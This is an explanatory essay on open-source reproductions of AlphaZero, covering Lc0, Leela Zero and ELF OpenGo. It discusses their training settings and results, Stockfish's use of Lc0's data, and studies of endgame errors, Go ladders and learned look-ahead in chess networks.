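Lc0 used one temperature for the whole game, and its developers had been looking for a value that would vary the openings without spoiling too many endgames. DeepMind avoided this problem by choosing moves at random only for the first 30 half-moves, 15 by each side. After that, both sides played the move they had searched most.

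Lc0's developers misread the preprint, but its wording was mostly to blame. Silver and colleagues wrote, "Moves are selected in proportion to the root visit count," and gave no limit. A few lines later, they added that everything was identical to AlphaGo Zero unless they had specified otherwise. AlphaGo Zero selected moves this way only for the first 30 moves of a game. A reader could take the sentence about visit counts as a new rule or as a short description of the old one. The second reading was right, and the preprint's list of differences from AlphaGo Zero supports it, since the list doesn't mention how the program chooses moves. But Lc0's developers took the sentence literally, and its literal meaning is false for most of a game.

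The AlphaGo Zero paper caused a related confusion by using the symbol $\pi$ both for the probabilities with which the program picks its moves and for the probabilities that the policy learns to imitate. If the two are the same, then after move 30 the policy should learn to give the most-searched move a probability of 100% and every other move 0%. In *[ANN] Announcing AlphaZero.jl*, the programmer of another open version called this notation misleading and concluded that the policy should always learn from the full visit counts.

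### The exchange of December 2018

The wording about visit counts did not change during a year of peer review. On 7 December 2018, the day after the Science paper came out, an Lc0 developer who posts as crem noticed that its text still gave no limit on the random choice of moves, while its pseudocode stopped it after 30 half-moves. The limit might have applied to the matches against Stockfish instead of training, because AlphaZero had also varied its first 30 half-moves in some of those games. crem asked Lai, who confirmed in *Alphazero news* that it applied to training. Pascutto replied that this was "a rather important difference" and would explain a lot about Lc0's endgame problems.

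Lc0's developers had already abandoned Test20 in November and were training a new series, Test30. They kept the exploration constant of 5.0 and tried to offset it with a technique called policy sharpening. When the paper appeared, they spent about ten days trying DeepMind's settings on Test30. They concluded that "AlphaZero parameters are good" and that policy sharpening was bad. They also concluded that changing settings mid-run makes the results hard to interpret, which is a reason for caution about the first two conclusions. Nobody trained two networks from scratch that differed only in temperature, so the Elo lost to that mistake is unknown.

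The developers stopped experimenting partly because the volunteers were losing patience. Lc0 was advancing through TCEC's divisions with an old Test10 network, but its strength had hardly changed in almost six months, and some contributors had left. On 19 December, the developers lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Networks usually improve fastest just after such a drop, and this one did too. The developers soon had a better network for the tournament, and contributors began to return. Because the drop came so soon after the change of settings, the improvement can't be credited to DeepMind's advice alone.

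Lc0's results before and after 6 December 2018 are different kinds of evidence, because new information about the method became available that day. The volunteers who trained the earlier networks had only DeepMind's published prose and equations, and they had several settings wrong. The heavy win over Stockfish 8 that Laskos reported on 7 December came from those earlier networks, since nobody could have trained a network with the new information by then. Their results are good evidence that the method works from random play and tolerates a fair amount of error in its settings.

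The developers had DeepMind's help with the later networks, including Test40, the series that won TCEC's Season 15 in 2019. By then they had also added squeeze-and-excitation layers, which help a network weigh its filters against each other and are not part of AlphaZero's published design. Test40 was a better engine than Test10, but it was a less exact copy of AlphaZero and not an independent test of the preprint.

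### Facebook's version

Facebook tested the same method in Go with far more computing power than the volunteers had. In *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, Tian and Zitnick (2018) said they had set out to reproduce AlphaGo Zero. They released ELF OpenGo, its code and its trained network on 2 May 2018, and first reported that it had beaten Leela Zero by 200 games to 0. After Leela Zero's developers pointed out a problem with the match, Facebook found that a faulty setup had given Leela Zero less time than intended. ELF OpenGo won the rerun 198–2, with 50 seconds per move for both sides. Facebook published the correction a day after the original announcement.

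Tian, Ma and colleagues published the full account a year later in *ELF OpenGo* (2019). They used 2,000 graphics cards to play the training games and eight more to adjust the network, which had 20 blocks of 256 filters and started from random weights. The main run took 16 days and would have taken about 88 years on a single card. It produced about 20 million games.

ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals, who ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. It ran on one graphics card at 50 seconds per move, and the humans had unlimited time. The network that won these games was an early prototype from April 2018. The team changed the code while training it, so not even Facebook can reproduce it. The network from the documented run never played the professionals. Tian and colleagues inferred that it was superhuman because it was about 150 Elo stronger than the prototype.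 The inference is reasonable, since a 150-point lead means scoring about 70% against the prototype.

Facebook's researchers found the same gaps in the published method as the volunteers, and they had the resources to test ways of filling some of them. They trained networks with exploration constants of 0.5, 1.5 and 5.0, and 1.5 was clearly the best. They also tested "virtual loss", a temporary penalty that stops parallel parts of a search from all examining the same line. A penalty of 1 worked well, but with a penalty of 0.1 the program won only 22% of its games against the standard version. They drew training positions from the most recent 500,000 games, as AlphaGo Zero did. DeepMind's pseudocode, which Lai quoted in *Alphazero news*, uses one million.

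The Facebook team had a problem that DeepMind had not described. Early in training, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned games that it might have won. This left fewer Black wins to learn from, which could have made the error worse. The team kept the error from reinforcing itself by training on equal numbers of Black and White wins.

Tian and colleagues also compared AlphaGo Zero's training procedure with AlphaZero's, training a small network with each for 12 hours. The AlphaZero version won 100–0. They had expected it to do better because it doesn't wait for a new network to pass a test match before using it. The result supports DeepMind's decision to drop the test, at least for small networks and short runs.

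Training was also unsteady, and self-play ratings didn't reliably track playing strength. When Tian and colleagues played successive networks against fixed opponents, the results swung widely from one network to the next, and lowering the learning rate didn't reduce the swings. For one stretch, the network became weaker but its self-play Elo didn't show the decline. This can happen because the self-play rating compares each network only with the one just before it, and a network can beat its predecessor while forgetting how to beat older ones. Lc0's volunteers saw the reverse over about 300 networks in 2018, when the self-play rating fell a long way while results against other engines held steady or improved. The project's guide for contributors advised them to ignore short-term changes in that rating and look at games against Stockfish and other engines.

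### How independent were these checks?

Leela Zero and Lc0 are not fully independent of each other. Lc0 started from Leela Zero's code and at first used the same exploration constant, so an error in one could easily have carried over to the other. ELF OpenGo is a better second check on Go because Facebook built it on its own software and ran its own training.

Once Facebook had released its network, however, Leela Zero's volunteers could use it too. Uberdude reported in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights* that someone had converted it to Leela Zero's format within days. The first conversion was faulty, and the organisers cancelled a planned match when the converted network lost badly. It is unclear from the discussion whether games played by Facebook's network later entered Leela Zero's training data. If they did, Leela Zero's later networks learned partly from another program's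 play and are weaker evidence that Leela Zero's own training worked.

This doubt does not apply to the Leela Zero network that lost 198–2, because it dates from 25 April 2018, a week before Facebook's release. Leela Zero had played about 7 million training games by then and was the strongest Go program available to the public. That month it finished third in an international tournament for Go programs in Fuzhou, China. Its loss to ELF OpenGo is not evidence against DeepMind's method, because ELF OpenGo had learned by nearly the same method, with a larger network and more computing power.

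None of these projects tested DeepMind's claim that, in shogi, AlphaZero overtook the champion engine Elmo in under two hours of training. A separate volunteer project, AobaZero, repeated AlphaZero's self-play training for shogi.

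## What did the open copies show about learning by self-play alone?

Leela Zero, Lc0 and ELF OpenGo all confirmed that self-play from random weights is enough to produce a very strong player. It may not always be the best way to produce one, and Pascutto expected Go and chess to differ in this respect. The best human Go players were far below the level that self-play eventually reached, so a network that learned from their games might start in the wrong direction. In chess, Stockfish was already close to the level self-play would reach, so learning from its games carried little risk, Pascutto wrote in *Announcing lczero*.

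### Learning from games that already exist

The programmer Mark Jordan avoided the computation that self-play requires by using supervised learning to train a network called Stein on games that other programs had already played. The network still starts from random weights, but learns to predict the moves and results in a fixed collection of games. Jordan paired Stein with Adam Treat's search program, Allie, to make AllieStein.

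Stein's first training games came mostly from CCRL, a public collection of games between chess engines, with some weak games from Lc0. Jordan said in a Chessdom interview, *Allie+Stein, the new neural network based engine entering TCEC S15*, that the resulting network was about 50 Elo weaker than Lc0's best. He then replaced the weak games with many newer ones from Lc0. By Season 16, later in 2019, most of the games Stein had learned from were self-play games. *The 16th Top Chess Engine Championship*, by Haworth and Hernandez, reports more than 40 million self-play games from Lc0 and more than 3 million games from CCRL.

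Jordan could train a new network in a week or two. Jordan told Chessdom that the same experiment would have taken Lc0 several months, even with 100 or 1,000 times as much computing power. But this comparison leaves out the computing power that Lc0's volunteers had already used to generate the 40 million games.

AllieStein finished half a point ahead of Lc0 in Season 16's top division, scoring 26 to 25.5 over 42 games. One of its wins came when Stockfish crashed in a position that Haworth and Hernandez considered defensible. A draw in that game would have left AllieStein level with Lc0, which lost no games. The result shows that a network with supervised training could compete with one that had learned by self-play, but it is very weak evidence that Stein was better.

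By 2021, Lc0's developers had both "T" networks, which learned by self-play, and "J" networks, which learned from the T networks' games. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) reported that the project used the J networks in tournaments because they were stronger.

Supervised training still needs someone to produce the games, and *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) proposes a way to manage with fewer. The method varies the games through the search rather than through a high temperature, which causes blunders. After about five visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the search stops refining its estimates of the opponent's replies and picks among them at random, in proportion to the visits each had received by then. The opponent's early misjudgements therefore continue to influence the search, which steers games towards positions that the network initially evaluates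 inaccurately.

With settings suitable for training, these games were up to 70 Elo stronger than ordinary self-play games. Joshi extrapolates from their quality that a few hundred thousand of them could replace AlphaZero's 44 million, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars. Confirming that saving would require a full training run.

### A network designed for chess

AlphaZero's network was convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring squares. A bishop in one corner of the board can attack the opposite corner, but information needs several layers to travel that far. In 2022 Lc0 switched to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, in which a single layer can combine information from the whole board.

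A plain transformer has no built-in information about where the squares are. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe the solution that Lc0 adopted, called Geometric Attention Bias. The network calculates a score for how much square $i$ should draw on square $j$:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{ij}(s)$$

The first term is standard, and the network computes its vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$, each with $d$ numbers, from the contents of the two squares. The second term, $B_{ij}(s)$, is new. The network compresses the whole position $s$ into a short summary and uses it to mix a set of learned 64-by-64 templates, which gives a bias for every pair of squares. In one example, White has a rook on c1 and Black has a pinned knight on c5. The first term is high for important pieces and the second is high for squares that a rook could reach from c1, so the knight gets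 the highest total.

Monroe and colleagues trained a network of this kind, with 191 million weights, on self-play games that Lc0 produced in April 2024. They compared it with a convolutional network of 195 million weights that Lc0 had used in tournaments. Both ran inside the full Lc0 engine on the same hardware, for 2,000 games at each of three time limits. The new network was 112, 111 and 105 Elo stronger, with a margin of error of 7. When each network played its policy's top move without search, the new one led by 278 Elo.

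These figures compare two finished networks, which may have differed in training data as well as design. A smaller experiment isolated the bias term by comparing transformers with about 4 million weights and the same training. The one with the new bias was 83 Elo stronger than one that used the simplest encoding of each square's location.

Early experiments by Monroe and colleagues help to explain why supervised training works so well. Their networks became equally strong whether convolutional networks or transformers had played the training games. The strength of the player mattered much more than its design. The 191-million-weight network also became stronger than the network whose games it had learned from.

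A network like this is still mostly *tabula rasa* by the AlphaZero preprint's definition. It learns its templates from self-play games, and nobody programmed in how a rook moves or what it is worth. Choosing a network that handles long diagonals well goes only somewhat further than matching the inputs and outputs to the board, which DeepMind allowed itself to do with AlphaZero.

The cost is to DeepMind's other claim, that one algorithm serves several games. Monroe and colleagues acknowledge that their bias is specialised to chess and that another game would need its own design. Lc0 gained more than 100 Elo partly by giving up that generality. (A small trace of the project's origins survives in the network's inputs, which still include a constant 0 and a constant 1. They were there to help convolutional networks find the edge of the board, and a transformer doesn't need them.)

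### Stockfish's use of Leela's data

In the January 2018 thread about Lc0, the programmer Daniel Shawul suggested that Stockfish might one day replace its handcrafted evaluation with a neural network and keep its search. Pascutto thought this would not work, because "you just cannot run NN evaluations fast enough to keep up" (*Announcing lczero*). Stockfish made this change in August 2020 with NNUE.

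The first version of this network was trained on evaluations of millions of positions from moderate-depth searches, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*. In June 2021, Stockfish switched to a network trained on Lc0's data. Leela Chess Zero welcomed the change in *The importance of open data* (2021), which explained that Lc0 had published its games under an open licence.

Stockfish's release notes show how much it has come to depend on this data. For version 14, the developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Lc0 with billions evaluated by Stockfish, and called the freedom to do so "essential for the progress made" (Stockfish). In the notes for version 17, they also called Lc0's data "essential" (Stockfish). With version 18, released in 2026, they introduced a training process that can use more than 100 billion positions from Lc0 (Stockfish).

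Both engines in the TCEC finals since mid-2021 have learned from Lc0's games, so those finals don't compare self-play with an alternative. The finals of Seasons 19 and 20 are more informative, because Stockfish won both with NNUE before it had any of Lc0's data. Self-play from random weights could produce a top chess engine, but by then another approach had produced the strongest one.

### Mistakes in solved endgames

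DeepMind and Facebook both called their programs superhuman because the programs had beaten the strongest humans, or other programs that had. The label describes results over whole games, and doesn't mean that a program plays perfectly or even that it is better than people at every part of the game. Outsiders could look for the weak parts when the networks were public.

Endgames are a good place to look, because programmers have solved every chess position with up to seven pieces. Haque and colleagues tested Lc0 on all the three- and four-piece positions where a player could go wrong. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They used a strong self-play network from 2021 and a weak one from the start of the same run, after only 60 updates. These are some of their counts:

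| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Mistakes, weak network alone | Mistakes, strong network alone | Mistakes, strong network with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against nothing | 8,596 | 390 | 5 | 0 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 |

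Across all the four-piece endings, the strong network with a modest search made 714 mistakes in 20.6 million positions, or about one in 29,000. That is extremely accurate for a program that nobody had taught any endgame theory, but it is not perfect, even with so few pieces.

More search usually helped, but a small search could choose a worse move than the policy alone. In one position the policy correctly gave the highest probability to a winning pawn move, but the value estimate was slightly better for a king move that only draws. Because of this difference, the search played the king move at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations, and chose the pawn move consistently only from about 2,700 simulations onward. A search of 800 simulations, the length AlphaZero used in training, would have trained the policy toward the wrong move here.

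These rates don't predict how often Lc0 errs in real games, because the test gave equal weight to every legal position, including many that would never occur. The test also counted any move that kept a win available as correct, so an engine could score perfectly without ever finishing the game. Lc0 had this kind of trouble finishing in game 65 of its first TCEC final.

Haque and colleagues also sorted positions by how many moves the win takes, and found that the network on its own made more mistakes in groups that contained few positions. This fits the idea that the network learns common situations well and rare ones badly, although the researchers did not count how often each kind had appeared in the training games.

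### Ladders in Go

A ladder is one of the first tactics a Go player learns. One player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones, the other keeps extending it, and the chase runs diagonally across the board. Each move is forced, so a beginner can follow the pattern to the end. The result often depends on a single stone on the far side of the board.

Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions throughout its training. Its error rate fell while the learning rate stayed fixed, rose again after each cut in the learning rate, and then recovered. The program still made mistakes at the end of the run, after about 20 million games. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

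The weakness also appeared in the prototype's games against professionals. ELF OpenGo's estimate of its winning chances sometimes dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attributed to weaknesses such as its handling of ladders, a tactic that beginners understand. The professionals could not keep the advantage and the program won all 20 games, so a program can be superhuman over a whole game even if it misreads a basic tactic.

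Tian and colleagues suspected that ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders came more from its convolutional network than from self-play. They thought this design was poorly suited to following a line across the board, so the network memorised particular ladders instead. Shawul pointed out in *Announcing lczero* that DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a hand-coded ladder feature. Adding a few lines of code for such a feature would have spared ELF OpenGo much of this trouble, but it would also have given the program knowledge of Go beyond the rules.

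ELF OpenGo was also not close to perfect play. Doubling its search still made the final network about 200 Elo stronger, whereas a program near perfect play would gain almost nothing.

### Does the network look ahead?

AlphaZero and its copies look ahead by searching. Within a single evaluation, the network might only recognise patterns, or it might also work through future moves. Erik Jenner and colleagues investigated this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using the policy of one of Lc0's transformers without search. They chose puzzles that the network solved but that were hard for a much weaker one, so simple rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough.

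In their main test, they ran the network on a puzzle, replaced its internal numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered board, and measured how far the odds of the correct move fell. The odds fell much further for some squares than for others, and one of those squares was where the player would move on the following turn, after the opponent's reply. They also found one part of the network that carries information from that square back to the destination of the first move. Cutting this single connection made the correct move much less likely. At least in these puzzles, the network was therefore computing a future move and using it to choose the present one.

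*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines. The network used information about the fifth move in a line (counting both sides' moves) and, much more weakly, the seventh, which seems to be near its limit. The strength of this effect varied greatly with the type of position. In a set of 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it had evaluated both.

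A network can also find the right move and then fail to play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied the final output step of the same transformer to each of its 15 layers, to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call "forgotten puzzles", an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these positions, so the look-ahead was still working.

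The correct moves were mostly checks, captures and sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues found that its later layers gave more weight to keeping its own king safe and limiting the opponent's threats. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 more, but it failed 129 that it had solved before.

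This is good evidence that a learned preference for safe moves overrides correct solutions. But with the change, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than recover answers the network had already found. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so part of the improvement probably comes from making the network more aggressive.

The training target did not cause the forgetting. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Lc0's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the network would have learned the right answer if these positions had come up in self-play. They probably almost never did, and caution is sensible in common positions. The full engine also recovers the forgotten moves if it searches for long enough.

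Self-play produced a network that is superhuman only when combined with a search. Playing without a search on the website Lichess, the network reached ratings of about 2,100 to 2,300, which is strong but well within human range.

### Which findings apply to AlphaZero?

Anyone can measure an engine's strength if its makers let them play against it, but most of these studies needed more access than that. Haque and colleagues had to run the policy without the search and compare networks from different stages of training. The look-ahead studies had to read and change the numbers inside the network, which requires the weights. Facebook tested ladders on its own program, but then published the networks and the test positions. AlphaZero's network has had no outside examination of this kind. McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside it in 2022, but their team included DeepMind's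 chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

The ladder results probably apply best to DeepMind's programs. ELF OpenGo's final network had the same design and size as AlphaZero's and learned by nearly the same method, and DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late. AlphaZero very likely made some mistakes in simple chess endgames too, since Haque and colleagues found such mistakes in an Lc0 network of the same general type. AlphaZero's error rate could be higher or lower than Lc0's, because the two programs' training differed in length and many details.

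The look-ahead results apply least to AlphaZero. The connection that Jenner and colleagues cut belongs to a transformer, and AlphaZero's convolutional network has no equivalent part. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several of Lc0's networks but tested the cause in only one. Both studies show that a network can learn from self-play games to look ahead. Only DeepMind can check whether AlphaZero's network did so.
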